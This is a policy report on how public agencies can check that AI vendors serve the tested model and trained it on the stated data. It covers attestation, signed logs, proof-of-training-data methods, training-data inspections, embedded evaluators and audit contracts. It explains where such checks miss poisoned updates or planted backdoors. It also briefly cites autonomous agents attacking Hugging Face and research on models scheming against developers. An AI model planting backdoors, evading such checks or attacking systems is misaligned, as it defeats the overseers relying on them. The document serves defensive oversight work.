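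The researchers demonstrated the system on Llama 3.1 with standard benchmarks, which doesn't show that a frontier developer could do the same across its whole service. The entire audit has to run inside the protected area, which suits automated tests better than an expert who improvises. Speed depends heavily on the hardware. Protected modes on recent AI processors typically slow a model that fits on one chip by a few per cent, mostly because data entering and leaving the chip has to be encrypted. Protected environments without access to AI processors are much slower. A frontier model also runs on many chips at once, often of several makes, and all of them would need to support attestation.

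The methods cover different changes, so a buyer with a serious concern will want more than one.

| Change | Statistical test of answers | Remote attestation |
|---|---|---|
| Compressed weights | Often detects it | Detects it |
| All requests sent to another model | Usually detects it | Detects it |
| A few requests sent to another model | Easily misses it | Detects it, if the serving program can't forward requests |
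| New system prompt | Detects it if the test answers change | Detects it only if the manifest includes the prompt |
| New filter | Detects it only if a test prompt triggers the filter | Detects it only if the filter runs on attested hardware |
| New weights under the old name | Usually detects it | Detects it |

### Terms that tie the test to the service

Few vendors will offer attestation for a whole commercial service today, but an agency can ask for simpler terms that make substitution harder to hide.

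**A version identifier** should cover the whole production system, because a model name and date usually identify the weights at best. The vendor should assign a new identifier whenever it changes the weights, their numerical precision, the system prompt, the filters, the tools, the settings or the rules for routing requests, and should return the identifier with every answer. If the service may use several models, the identifier should show which one replied. The acceptance certificate then names the identifier of the version that passed and applies only to that version.

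**Signed logs** make it riskier for a vendor to lie about which model is in service. For each answer, the vendor signs a record of the time, the version identifier, and hashes of the request and the answer. Each record also includes a hash of the one before it, so removing or rewriting an entry breaks the chain. The agency should receive its copy straight away, because a vendor with the only copy could rebuild the whole log. The vendor can still sign a false entry, but it can't change its account later, and examiners can check that account by rerunning a sample of requests on the preserved files.

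The vendor should have to give **notice of every change**, good or bad, instead of meeting only the narrower duty in GSA's clause. An automatic log is enough for changes to prompts and filters, but the vendor should announce a change to the weights or their precision early enough for the agency to retest the model before the change takes effect. Urgent security fixes need an exception, though it should probably be narrow, given Markey's worry about patches. The vendor could install the fix at once, report it within a day and submit it for testing afterwards.

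Agencies should also ask to share one government configuration wherever their needs allow, so that one department can use another's test results. Britain's inspectors had to analyse five versions of a single base station, and testers would face the same duplication if an AI vendor used a different prompt and filter set for every department.

The timing of this check matters as much as the contract's wording. Huawei promised full code and build environments only in December 2016, six years after the centre opened, when its equipment was already in use throughout the country's networks. An AI buyer should make the vendor show that the model tested is the one it will run before the buyer accepts the service, while refusing it is still easy. After that, if the vendor can't show which version is running, the agency should treat the system as untested and be free to stop using it for sensitive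 work until the vendor can.

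## Checking what the model was trained on

Matching hashes can show that the live model is the one the agency tested, but not how the vendor made it. Testing reveals little about that either. If the developer trained on the questions in a public benchmark, the model's score will overstate its ability. A small number of planted documents can also give a model a backdoor that testers will probably miss.

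An agency can get three grades of evidence about what a model was trained on: the vendor's own summary of the data, an inspection of the data on the vendor's premises, and technical proof that the stated data produced the model. Each grade costs more than the one before and makes it harder for a dishonest vendor to mislead the agency. All three depend on the vendor having kept the right records.

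### The records of a training run

After the initial training on text, the developer refines the model. In training with human feedback, people compare the model's answers, and the training favours the ones they prefer. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Much of the material for reinforcement learning is therefore created during the training run.

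| Record | Does the developer keep it anyway? | What the contract should order preserved |
|---|---|---|
| Data inventory and licences | Probably, to pay suppliers and answer lawsuits | The exact version of each source, with hashes and collection dates |
| Filtering code | The current version, at least | The code used for each model, and a sample of what it removed |
| Intermediate copies of the model | Yes during the run, perhaps not for long afterwards | Copies at regular intervals, with the random seeds and the order of the data |
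| Human feedback | Uncertain | Instructions to the raters and their original ratings |
| Reinforcement-learning material | Uncertain, because the attempts take up a lot of space | Tasks, scoring programs and a random sample of attempts |
| Training logs | Probably, for a while | Settings, restarts and changes that engineers made by hand |
| Safety tests | Final results, probably | All results, including failures and tests of intermediate copies |

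Developers publish little about how long they keep things, so the middle column is mostly inference from what they need for their own work. Intermediate copies are better documented. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) notes that developers routinely save them throughout large runs.

The agency has to issue the preservation order before training, because nobody can reconstruct a lost random seed or a deleted rating afterwards. If the base model already exists, the agency can only ask the vendor to preserve the remaining records and list what is missing. It can still issue the order before the first run for fine-tuning and future versions.

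Storing intermediate copies of a model is affordable. To restart training from one, an engineer needs both the model's parameters and the optimiser state, the running averages that the training program uses to size each step. Together these commonly take 14 bytes per parameter, or 14 terabytes for a trillion-parameter model. At an assumed price of $20 per terabyte per month, a hundred copies would cost $28,000 a month to store. Ten copies would cost $2,800 a month and would still let an examiner rerun part of the training.

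The contract should also require a guide to the files. In a lawsuit described below, OpenAI told its opponents that it had no documentation explaining every field in its conversation logs.

### Summaries that the law already requires

Under the EU's AI Act, the developer of a general-purpose model must publish a summary of its training content, using the European Commission's template. This requirement has applied to new models since August 2025, and older ones have until August 2027. The developer names large public datasets and can describe licensed private data in general terms. It also lists the top 10% of the web domains it scraped, ranked by how much content it took. This list would probably leave out a small site with planted documents, because it omits the other 90% of domains.

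In the EU, the developer must document where its training data came from, how it selected and cleaned the data, and how it trained the model, and must give this technical documentation to the Commission's AI Office on request. Developers that sign the EU's code of practice also promise to keep earlier versions of the documentation for ten years after the model goes on the market. A government department buying a subscription has no right to see the AI Office's copy.

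Since January 2026, California's AB 2013 has required developers who offer generative AI to Californians to post a "high-level summary" of their training data. The summary must cover 12 items, including the datasets' sources or owners, their approximate size, when the developer collected them, and whether they contain copyrighted works, personal information or synthetic data. A company that substantially changes a model by fine-tuning it must also post a summary. The buyers with most reason to worry about planted data benefit least from these laws, because AB 2013 exempts systems with a military or national security purpose that only a federal body can use, and the EU's AI Act excludes military uses.

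Neither law lets a buyer compare the summary with the data. A dishonest vendor could leave out a source, hide it in a phrase like "publicly available web data", or post an old summary for a new model. Even an honest summary may not help much, since a buyer can't tell from a list of domains whether the developer trained on a particular benchmark.

### The New York Times inspects OpenAI's data

The fullest public record of an inspection comes from a copyright lawsuit. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 for training models on millions of its articles, and other publishers later brought similar cases. Most of the detail comes from a motion for sanctions that the publishers, who call themselves the News Plaintiffs (2026), filed in July. The motion presents only the publishers' side, and OpenAI disputes it.

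In February 2024 the Times asked OpenAI for a list of every item in its training datasets. OpenAI offered to let the publishers inspect the data instead, under a protocol the parties would negotiate, and they argued for the next five months. At a hearing in September, OpenAI said it had no tools to search the datasets efficiently. It proposed a "sandbox", a single room in San Francisco with laptops it would provide, and the court ordered it to set this up. The law firms for the Times and the Daily News had no offices in the city, so their lawyers and experts had to fly across the country.

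According to Dataconomy's *OpenAI reportedly deleted evidence in NY Times copyright lawsuit* (2024), OpenAI provided two virtual machines (simulated computers running on its own hardware), and the publishers' teams spent more than 150 hours searching from 1 November. The publishers complained of nearly a dozen disruptions in the first week. They said OpenAI had refused to install some software they sent in advance and had shut down searches in progress.

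On 14 November OpenAI's engineers erased the publishers' programs and search results from one of the machines. OpenAI recovered most of the files, but without their names and folders they were of little use. Karpan (2024) reported in *NYT To OpenAI* that the publishers' lawyers said they had lost a week's worth of results. OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit* says instead that the Times asked for a change to the machine's setup, and that this change wiped the folder structure of a temporary drive the Times was wrongly using for storage. OpenAI says that no data was lost and the Times only had to run its searches again.

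Both sides agree that the folder structure disappeared but dispute whose fault it was. A contract can make fault matter less by giving inspectors storage with automatic backups and barring the vendor from changing a machine without the inspectors' written consent.

The parties then spent three months negotiating searches that OpenAI would run itself. The News Plaintiffs now say OpenAI already had suitable tools. They rely on April 2026 testimony about Project Giraffe, an internal effort to study how often the models reproduced existing text. They say its staff had built tools to search the training data for Times articles. OpenAI had told the court in 2025 that the Giraffe tool didn't work the way the publishers wanted, and in 2026 that the analysis answered a different but closely related question. The public version of the motion redacts much of the testimony, so outsiders can't tell how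 useful the tools would have been. An agency should ask the vendor for a sworn list of its search tools and past searches before sending inspectors.

### The fight over logs

The publishers also wanted ChatGPT's conversation logs, to see how often it repeated their articles. In May 2025 the magistrate judge, Ona Wang, ordered OpenAI to preserve all logs that it would otherwise delete. The Washington Examiner's *OpenAI slams New York Times for demanding ChatGPT logs* explains that this included chats users had deleted. Wang later let the company return to its normal deletion policy. The publishers allege that OpenAI kept deleting logs while the order was in force.

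The publishers had asked for a sample of 120 million conversations and settled for 20 million. OpenAI (2025) then objected to handing over even those, arguing that the disclosure was out of proportion to the case and invaded the privacy of people uninvolved in it, but it lost. In December 2025, OpenAI produced the sample with 19 billion redactions, roughly a thousand per conversation, and Wang called the result "unusable". OpenAI produced a version with fewer redactions in January, a week before fact-finding ended. The publishers say that about a tenth of the conversations originally selected had been deleted or replaced by then.

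They also learned that OpenAI already had a set of 78 million conversations with identifying details removed. In March 2026 Wang ordered the company to produce 88 million logs from before it installed a filter against reproducing protected text, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026). In May OpenAI said the 78 million conversations had been on the inspection machine since April 2025. If so, the publishers had been demanding data they could already have examined, which is a good reason to have an index.

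OpenAI denies obstruction, and a spokesman called the allegations "blatantly false", according to MTSU's *News outlets urge judge to sanction OpenAI*. MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets’ sanctions motion seeks to ‘rewrite history’* (2026) quotes OpenAI's defence that it spent "hundreds of hours and millions of dollars" on one of the largest productions in American litigation. The privacy objection is strong because the logs belonged to millions of people who were not part of the case. An agency can avoid most of this privacy problem by asking only for its own logs and for training records.

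Confidentiality limits applied throughout the inspection. The publishers worked on OpenAI's machines, and OpenAI handed over the logs under access controls meant to stop the Times from copying or printing irrelevant conversations. An agency should expect similar limits and settle in advance what its inspectors may write down and which officials may read their report.

In September 2026 OpenAI asked the court to rule, without a trial, that training on the articles was fair use, a legal exception to copyright. The US government took OpenAI's side, as AFP's *US government sides with OpenAI in New York Times copyright lawsuit* (2026) reported, and the publishers opposed the request in October. Rijo's *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (2026) described the fair use question as still open on 2 November, and the court had apparently not ruled on sanctions either.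 A decision on fair use won't give agencies a right to see training data.

### What an inspection can miss

The publishers could ask a judge to issue orders, and they had a lot of money. *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (O'Brien and Noveck, 2026) puts the Times's spending on lawsuits against AI companies at more than $28 million, including a separate case against Perplexity. The publishers also knew exactly which text they were looking for, whereas an agency worried about planted documents may not know what they contain.

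Random sampling can miss many bad documents. If an auditor checks 3,000 randomly chosen documents and finds no bad ones, the auditor can conclude only that the share of bad documents is below about 0.1%. A collection of ten billion documents could still include up to about ten million bad ones. Inspection is better suited to specific questions, such as whether the data contains a given benchmark, a leaked government file or a website known to spread propaganda.

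A dishonest vendor can also show the inspectors the wrong data. It could remove an embarrassing dataset before they arrive, or show them the data for an earlier model. If the vendor deposits hashes of the data before the contract is awarded, inspectors can detect later changes, but the vendor could have hashed a copy it had already cleaned. To rule this out, the inspectors would need evidence that the files they were shown produced the model's weights.

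### Proving that the data produced the model

Choi and colleagues call such evidence a "proof of training data". They consider a developer that wants to hide some of what it trained on, and an examiner who lacks the resources to repeat the whole training run.

1. Before training, the developer computes a hash of every item in the dataset, joins the hashes to a random number of its own, and hashes the result to get a seed. A public formula turns this seed into the model's random starting weights and the order in which it will see the data. Changing one character anywhere in the dataset changes the whole order, so the developer can't later invent a different dataset that fits the same run.
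2. The developer trains the model and saves a copy after each stretch of data. It gives the examiner the data, the code, the settings and the saved copies.
3. The examiner recomputes the seed and checks the starting weights and the order.
4. The examiner looks for fresh memories. A model is temporarily better at predicting text it has just trained on. For a text *d* and a saved copy *W*, memorisation is the model's average error on text kept out of training, minus its error on *d*. This number should jump at the first copy saved after the model trained on *d*. If the developer made up a copy, the jump is missing.
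5. The examiner estimates how much of the stated data the developer skipped. Take the jumps for the text kept out of training and find the value that marks off the lowest tenth. If the developer skipped a whole stretch, about a tenth of its texts will also fall below that value. If only 1% do, the developer skipped at most about a tenth of the stretch.
6. The examiner measures how far the weights moved between saved copies. An unusually large move suggests undeclared data, or two different runs that someone has joined together.
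7. The examiner retrains a few stretches, chosen at random or because they look suspicious, and checks that the results land close to the saved copies. They won't match exactly, because the hardware introduces small random differences.

The main experiments used GPT-2, a model with 124 million parameters, trained on about 8.8 billion tokens. Tests on published copies of other models with up to 1 billion parameters showed a stronger memory effect in larger models. Checking 1% of the data took 1.3% as much computation as the original training, not counting any retraining.

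The checks exposed joined runs and made-up copies, and could flag even small amounts of skipped data. Added data was harder to detect. The memory test can't find it because the examiner doesn't know which texts to try. In one experiment, adding 5% undeclared computer code to a single stretch of training moved the weights suspiciously far, and retraining confirmed the problem.

Retraining is the most reliable check and the most expensive. Suppose a $200 million training run is divided into 100 stretches and the examiner retrains five, picked at random, for $10 million, or 5% of the cost of the run. If the developer tampered with 20 stretches, the examiner has a 68% chance of picking at least one of them. If it tampered with only one, the chance is 5%.

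Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their method could miss a modest amount of data added to a few stretches of the run, or small edits to the finished weights, and that either might be enough to plant a backdoor. They also note that the method doesn't work for reinforcement learning, because the developer can't hash data that doesn't exist yet. This matters more now than in 2023, because reinforcement learning has become a large part of frontier model training. The examiner also needs access to the data, weights and code, and to hardware that can repeat parts of the run. The researchers suggest using a secure computing cluster that both sides trust, or having the developer rerun a stretch itself and save copies at closer intervals.

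### Progress since 2023

*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) moves most of the checking into the training run. Its software records a fingerprint of the weights, the optimiser state and the data at every update. It signs each record and chains it to the one before, then replays a random 1% of the updates to check them. Someone can later check whether the run included a particular text. Liu and Sharma tested the software on models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters, and at the largest size training took at most 19% longer. In these tests, it reliably caught added data, which the low-compute memory test from 2023 misses.

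The added data in those tests was spread evenly through the run. With 1% of updates replayed, an examiner has about a 95% chance of catching at least one of 300 altered updates, but only a 10% chance if ten were altered. Liu and Sharma cite research finding that the number of documents needed to poison a model stays nearly constant as models grow, so a dishonest trainer might fit all the poisoned documents into a few updates. The practical version also relies on a scrambled program that runs on the trainer's own machine, and assumes that the trainer can't forge or modify it. That assumption may be reasonable for researchers entering a public leaderboard, but a frontier developer with hundreds of engineers is more capable of tampering with the program.

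Zero-knowledge proofs offer stronger guarantees. They let a developer prove that it carried out a calculation correctly without revealing the data or weights, which would answer most objections about trade secrets. But they are slow. Liu and Sharma cite one system that takes just under a second per update for a model with 10 million parameters. If the time grew in proportion to size, one update of a trillion-parameter model would take about 28 hours, and a full training run has many thousands of updates. *OVIG* (2026), which proposes a check that needs less computation, also describes current proof systems as computationally demanding and hard to deploy for routine training of large models.

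Nobody seems to have demonstrated any of these methods on a frontier model. The largest test described here used a 2-billion-parameter model and two processors, while a frontier training run may use tens of thousands of processors. The developer would also have to build the recording into its training software before training, so a government cannot use a contract to get this kind of proof for a model already on sale.

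Fine-tuning is a more realistic place to start. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) points out that when a developer trains only a small adapter, the base model stays fixed and there is much less to prove. An agency may not need any cryptography to check the adapter. It can pay to have an examiner watch the vendor repeat the tuning job with the same examples, seed and settings, and check that the two adapters nearly match. If the original job cost $5,000, the repeat would cost another $5,000. The check reveals nothing about the base model's training.

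Even a perfect proof shows only that a particular set of weights was trained on a particular set of files. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) argues that verifying the training means little without credible claims about the data. Someone still has to find out where the files came from, whether the developer had permission to use them, and whether another model generated them.

### What the buyer's contract should add

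An agency can start with the public summaries, which are free. The standard federal audit clause probably adds little, because the Supreme Court read it narrowly in *Bowsher v. Merck*. GSA's June draft exempted trade secrets from disclosure. The agency therefore has to secure access to any further information in its own contract.

- **A signed statement for each version.** It should cover every stage of training, name the version identifier, and list what changed since the previous version. A senior employee should sign it, so that an omission becomes a false statement to the customer.
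- **Answers to specific questions.** The agency can ask whether the training data included its test cases, its own records or a named source, and how the vendor checked. The vendor can run the search itself while an examiner watches, which is much cheaper than a room in San Francisco.
- **Hashes of the datasets**, which the vendor deposits with the escrow agent before award and again for each new version.
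- **Working conditions for inspectors**, including a minimum number of hours, the vendor's own search tools, software that both sides approve in advance, and backed-up storage.
- **A preservation order** for the records in the table above, which takes effect before any fine-tuning and doesn't extend to other customers' conversations.
- **A repeatable tuning job**, if the agency pays for one. The vendor fixes the seed and the order of the data beforehand and keeps everything needed to run the job again.

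For ordinary office software, the signed statement and a few specific questions are probably enough. A full inspection makes sense where planted data could do serious harm. An agency that wants proof of what a future base model was trained on has to ask before the developer starts training it, and few agencies are large enough customers for the developer to agree.

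## Choosing who carries out the checks

Few agencies could inspect a training run themselves, even if they had the contractual right to, so the contract should specify who will do it for them. The entries below describe a typical case, and a particular office may be much better or worse.

| | Skill | Independence | Security clearance | Cost to the agency | Power to publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
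| Buying agency | Knows the work, seldom knows AI | Weak, because it chose the product | Has cleared staff | Staff time | Whatever the contract allows |
| Inspector general or national audit office | Good with records and interviews, short of AI specialists | Strong | Usually available | Little | Strong |
| Government AI institute | High | Independent of vendors, though not of ministers | Available | Low, if the institute agrees to help | Often depends on its agreement with the developer |
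| Private auditor | Highest at the best firms | Depends on who pays | Has to be arranged | High | Whatever the contract allows |
| Group of buyers | Can hire the best | Fairly strong | Limited to what all members' examiners hold | Shared | Members have to agree |

The agency should run the tests on its own kind of work, because nobody else knows how much harm a wrong answer would do. But officials who picked a product have reason not to look hard for its faults. Audit offices and inspectors general don't have that conflict of interest, but an agency can't direct them to examine each new version.

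Government institutes have specialists that most agencies lack. OpenAI already works with the American and British institutes, as it explained in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). An institute that relies on developers' goodwill for early access may hesitate to embarrass them, so an agency that asks for its help should give it a contractual right of access.

Private auditors must also protect what they learn. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models in March, and probed its systems in May but failed to reach internal data. METR believes they got nothing sensitive. An auditor that works for several developers attracts attackers, as a shared escrow agent does, so sensitive files should stay on the vendor's machines. For a classified system, the agency also needs examiners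 who already hold clearances when the contract starts.

An in-depth assessment can be affordable if agencies share the cost. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes one that took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff eleven weeks. At the staff cost assumed for escrow, $250,000 a year each, that is about $130,000. One office would struggle to justify that for its own subscription, but twenty agencies splitting it would pay under $7,000 each. The actual cost could be higher, because people with these skills may well cost twice as much and the estimate leaves out computing.

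### Banks that audit together

European banks already share audits of this kind. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, sets out what financial firms must include in their contracts for technology services. If a service supports a critical or important function, the contract must give the firm "unrestricted rights of access, inspection and audit". The firm can send its own staff or appoint someone else, and its regulator gets the same rights. Examiners may copy important documents on site, and the supplier must cooperate. If an inspection would affect other customers' rights, the firm and the supplier can agree on another form of assurance.

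A supplementary EU regulation from 2024 lets several customers of one supplier organise a pooled audit. Firms may also use certificates and audit reports that the supplier provides, but for critical functions they can't rely on those alone indefinitely. They have to check that the reports cover the systems they use, and keep the right to do their own audit. That right lets a firm investigate a concern that the other customers don't share.

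Amazon, Google and Microsoft accepted this and offer financial customers contract terms written to match DORA, though they prefer customers to start with existing certificates. They already had experience with customer audits, because European financial firms formed the Collaborative Cloud Audit Group in 2017, and it has since examined all three companies. A cloud company that refused these terms would risk losing most of Europe's banks as customers, because the law requires every bank to ask for them. A single agency negotiating with an AI developer has far less leverage.

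Customers that have audit rights don't always use them. In early 2024, when banks were still under older guidelines with similar audit terms, the European Central Bank reported that more than one in ten of their contracts for critical functions broke the rules, and that many of those had not been audited. To supplement customers' own audits, DORA lets European supervisors inspect the most important suppliers directly and charge them for it. The first list of these suppliers, published in November 2025, had 19 companies. It included the three largest cloud providers but not Anthropic or OpenAI.

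DORA is a good model for who may enter and who pays, but a weaker one for what examiners should look for. Cloud auditors mostly check security and backups against established standards. Cotra writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that AI companies don't yet make structured safety claims that an outsider could cleanly confirm or refute, and that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control. She worries that talk of "auditing" is premature.

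A group of public buyers could begin with narrower questions that can be answered, such as which data sources the developer recorded and whether its test results are complete. The answers are the same for every customer of a given base model, but each agency would still test its own configuration. In the United States, GSA could organise the shared checks, since it already negotiates for the whole government.

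### What Anthropic and OpenAI opened up

Some outsiders now work inside the leading developers, though no buyer demanded it. After details emerged of how OpenAI's autonomous agents had attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both promised in September 2026 to give independent evaluators "employee-like" access.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that a METR team had started to receive employee-level access. SecureBio and Accenture are also working as evaluators. Six METR staff have company laptops, office space and roughly the same tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified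 (Сизов, 2026, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, in Ukrainian).

Even narrow categories of redaction can cover much of the evidence. METR had been working inside Anthropic since August, studying how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives its main conclusions freely, but says that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could speed up other developers. METR listed which evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing, but they can't check the reasoning.

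OpenAI started with stricter terms. The contract excerpts it released in 2025 required testers to get written approval before publishing anything, and treated the terms of the agreement as confidential. After evaluating GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, METR (2026) said that OpenAI's review had not changed METR's conclusions. But OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusions that depended on non-public information, so METR warned the public not to treat the evaluation as robust oversight.

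The arrangements in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, announced on 16 November, are an improvement on that. There are four assessors, each with its own brief:

- Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory, will spend six weeks reviewing some of OpenAI's tests for deception and similar behaviour.
- Apollo Research, which studies whether models scheme against their developers, will have six people there for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).
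- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, setting its own priorities within the agreed access.
- Goodfire, which analyses models' internal activity, will mainly help OpenAI's researchers make safety improvements.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce's access isn't comparable to an employee's. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, says that only two of the assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal messages. If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI answered that no standards for this work exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people,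 and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Broad, close to what internal risk staff see | A set of agreed questions for each assessor |
| Redaction | Fixed categories, no veto | Confidential information, and all results on internal-only models in Transluce's case |
| Publication delay | METR's acceleration report appeared a week after the work ended | OpenAI reviews reports first and wants time to fix problems |
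| Payment | No fee to METR, but free use of the models | No fee to Transluce, but OpenAI pays for computing |
| Ending it | Access is voluntary | The Transluce and Apollo pilots expire, and OpenAI decides on requests for more access |

### Goodwill or a contractual right

An agency could simply read what these evaluators publish, which costs nothing. The evaluators see material that an ordinary government customer could not get by asking, and they have been willing to criticise the companies they review. In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* from February 2026, METR found that Anthropic's report did not adequately support its conclusion. In November, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low but thought the models might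 already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

A voluntary arrangement is also easy to change, which helps while evaluators are still learning what to ask for. METR supports trying out such arrangements without the friction of a formal oversight relationship. A government that wrote detailed rules into a five-year contract today would probably commit itself to some wrong ones.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argued that METR has too few staff, lacks real independence, and holds no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those people. An accountant with similar ties might have to step aside. Gyges goes too far in dismissing METR's work entirely, given what it has published since, but is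 right about revocation. An evaluator whose access can be revoked can still report a problem, but can't make the company allow a follow-up check.

A more ordinary objection for a public buyer is that these evaluators study a different problem, whether models might deceive or escape their developers during training and internal use. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development. This work matters to everyone, but it won't tell a benefits office whether its vendor changed a filter last month, and no assessor has agreed to examine that office's logs.

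The agency also has a better claim than the public to the redacted evidence. Anthropic withheld it to avoid helping competitors, and sharing it with an agency that keeps it confidential would not help them. Transluce will give an unredacted report to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so adding a government recipient would not require a new kind of document. It therefore seems sensible to use the voluntary reports as evidence about the base model and to write into the contract a right to checks on the agency's own service and access to what the public version leaves out.

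### Terms to settle before award

Several 2026 proposals offer wording to start from. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, covers independence, transparency and protection from retaliation, and points to the AEF-1 standard, which some evaluators already use. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessment, with detailed public reports at least every quarter. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) would have evaluators verify or refute the developer's specific safety claims. This last approach suits procurement well and partly addresses Cotra's complaint, because a buyer can require the vendor to write its claims in checkable form before the contract is signed.

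The buyer should choose the examiner from a list both sides accept before award. Under Transluce's agreement, OpenAI approves each person and can screen for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. A vendor could fairly keep the right to object on those grounds if it had to give its reasons within, say, ten working days. An unfavourable past report should not count as a reason. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports a point from Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. The examiner should therefore leave the agency enough detail for a second team to repeat the work.

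An evaluator's main conflicts of interest are financial. The Forum's letter rules out evaluators that a frontier company owns, governs or has other significant business with, and any payment that depends on the findings. METR takes no donations from AI companies or their employees and relies on grants and gifts, as IT之家's *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026) reported in Chinese. It can afford to because, by its own account, it raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. Most auditors can't, so the buyer or the buyers' group should pay the fee. Payment by the vendor doesn't always undermine the checks, though, as Huawei's British evaluation centre showed.

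Examiners who hope for a job or takeover offer from the vendor also have an obvious reason to be lenient. For example, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. The contract should make examiners disclose job offers, takeover talks and close personal ties, and bar them from working for the vendor for about a year afterwards.

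The examiner should keep what it learns confidential from outsiders, but the client agency, its inspector general and any other agency using the same version should all be able to read the full report. The examiner should also be free to publish the conditions it worked under, as Apollo can at OpenAI.

An examiner who finds something dangerous shouldn't wait for the quarterly report to disclose it. Transluce can take disputes to OpenAI's executives and then to the board committee, or straight to the committee, but both routes stay within the OpenAI organisation. A public contract should also name an official at the agency whom the examiner must tell within 24 hours, at the same time as the vendor. Other government users of the same model should be told next. The vendor should have no right to delay either message.

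The developer can reasonably ask to delay publication of the findings. The principles OpenAI issued in September include time to fix problems first, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, and publishing an unfixed security hole would help attackers. A 30-day limit would be enough for most findings, with an extension only while the hole remains open.

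Redactions should be allowed only on listed grounds, and each should have a written reason and an expiry date. The examiner should be able to say publicly how far a redaction weakens the evidence. Apollo's terms bar it from publishing what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently, though it may disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something. This restriction is worth refusing, and an agency should ask for the employee's account itself, marked as unconfirmed, with the vendor's reply beside it.

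## Making the vendor comply

Even the best examiner needs the vendor to hand over records and open its systems when asked. Once the contract is signed, a vendor can limit or refuse this help, and some buyers never ask for it. Public bodies that bought ordinary software have had all of these problems.

### A ration of audit queries

The British Post Office runs its branches on Horizon, an accounting system that Fujitsu supplies. For years, when Horizon showed a shortfall at a branch, the Post Office demanded the money from the subpostmaster in charge, and it prosecuted many subpostmasters. Bugs in Horizon had caused some of these shortfalls. The Independent's *The Post Office scandal in numbers* puts the number of wrongful prosecutions at about 1,000.

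Fujitsu kept an audit trail of every Horizon transaction, and the contract let the Post Office order extracts from it, called audit record queries. Fujitsu's *Service Description for Implementation and maintenance of security policy and procedures* (2003) set the annual limit at 330 queries or 4,620 "query days", whichever the Post Office reached first. A query day was one day of one branch's records. The limit later rose to 720 queries a year and stayed there for most of Horizon's life.

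| | From 2003 | From September 2004 |
|---|---|---|
| Queries a year | 330 | 720 |
| Query days a year | 4,620 | 15,000 |
| Branches the Post Office could check for a full year | 12 | 41 |
| Annual charge | £670,000 | About £840,000 |

Emails in the same file as Fujitsu's service description show that the Post Office, which had many thousands of branches, cut its own allowance from 500 queries to 330 to save money, without consulting the security team that used them. By July 2004 the team had almost run out for the year. Graham Ward, the casework manager, wrote that colleagues knew how hard the logs were to get and "thus don't bother asking for them". Another manager, Tony Utting, wrote that his team was avoiding requests wherever possible to save the quota.

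The 390 extra queries cost about £436 each, which is little compared with the cost of a criminal trial. But the security team had no money for them, and the people who had negotiated the saving thought the team should find the money. Staff seem to have made full use of the larger allowance once the Post Office bought it. *Third Corporate Statement of Fujitsu Services Limited* (Patterson, 2023) mentions a request of 4 November 2005 numbered 421 to 423 for that financial year. If the numbers ran in sequence, the Post Office was making about 60 requests a month, the rate that 720 a year allows.

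Fujitsu's *Phase 4 Written Closing Submissions* (2024) to the public inquiry correctly state that Fujitsu never charged for individual queries. The annual charge rose if the Post Office chose a higher limit, and the Post Office had agreed to the limits and could renegotiate them. *Security Management Service* (Boardman, 2023) still lists the limit of 720, with options to raise it to 1,020 or 1,500 on three months' notice.

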